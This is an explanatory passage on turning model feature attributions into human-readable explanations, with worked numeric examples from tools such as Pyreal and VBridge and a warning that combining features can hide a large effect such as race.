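Translation avoids the loss of accuracy because the model stays the same. It works best when each readable feature corresponds to one model feature. Suppose a model receives standardised income, with an average of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, and adds 3 points per standard deviation. An income of $80,000 is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so it contributes 4.5 points. The translated explanation can replace "1.5" with "$80,000" and keep the 4.5. If it also states the model's weight, that must be converted from 3 points per standard deviation to 3 points per $20,000.

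Several features can also share one label if their attributions are additive. Suppose latitude contributes −$30,000 to the predicted house price for a block in San Bruno, and longitude contributes +$50,000. *Pyreal* adds them and reports the location's contribution as "San Bruno: +$20,000". That total is exact for this block, but other blocks in San Bruno have different coordinates and may have different totals. One participant in the *Pyreal* study complained that the neighbourhood did not give an accurate location.

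When an explanation combines several features into one, it may need different rules for combining their values and their contributions to the prediction. In a forest dataset that Zytek and colleagues use as an example, one patch of land is 450 metres from water horizontally and 56 metres vertically. The total distance is about 453 metres by Pythagoras's theorem, not the sum of 506. If the two distances contributed +2 and −1 to a prediction, their joint contribution would still be the sum, +1.

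Adding attributions does not work for some summaries of them, such as the average absolute attribution, a common measure of a feature's overall importance.

| | Latitude | Longitude | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| House A | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| House B | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Average absolute attribution | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Adding the importances of latitude and longitude gives 4, but the importance of location is 1 because the two contributions cancel for House A. An analyst therefore has to add the attributions for each house before taking absolute values. Even for a single prediction, this sum may differ from the Shapley value that the group would receive as one feature, as with one-hot columns.

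Translation can also add detail that the model never received. If a model receives only the age band "30 to 39", *Pyreal* can assign the band's contribution to the original age and report "age 34: +5". A reader might then expect a slightly different contribution for a 35-year-old, although the model treats all ages in the band alike. Reporting "age 34, in the band 30 to 39: +5" avoids this mistake. An explanation can also safely add a label to a value, such as "subalpine" beside an elevation of 3,179 metres, because the attribution stays the same and the reader can still see the number.

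Translating an aggregate back into raw data is harder because many sets of raw data can produce the same aggregate, just as many coordinates fall in the same neighbourhood. An instruction to lower an average heart rate from 95 to 80, for example, does not specify a new signal. *VBridge* links features to the patient's data without this reconstruction. The clinician can see which signal the average came from, but the attribution still applies to the average.

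Combining features into one concept can mislead even when their contributions are summed exactly. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could hide race inside a concept called "socioeconomic factors" when explaining a model that predicts reoffending. Suppose race adds 12 points to a defendant's risk score, employment subtracts 9 and neighbourhood subtracts 2. The combined concept contributes only +1, which conceals the largest effect, that of race. A judge might find the concept easier to read, but an ethicist needs to see the three separate contributions.
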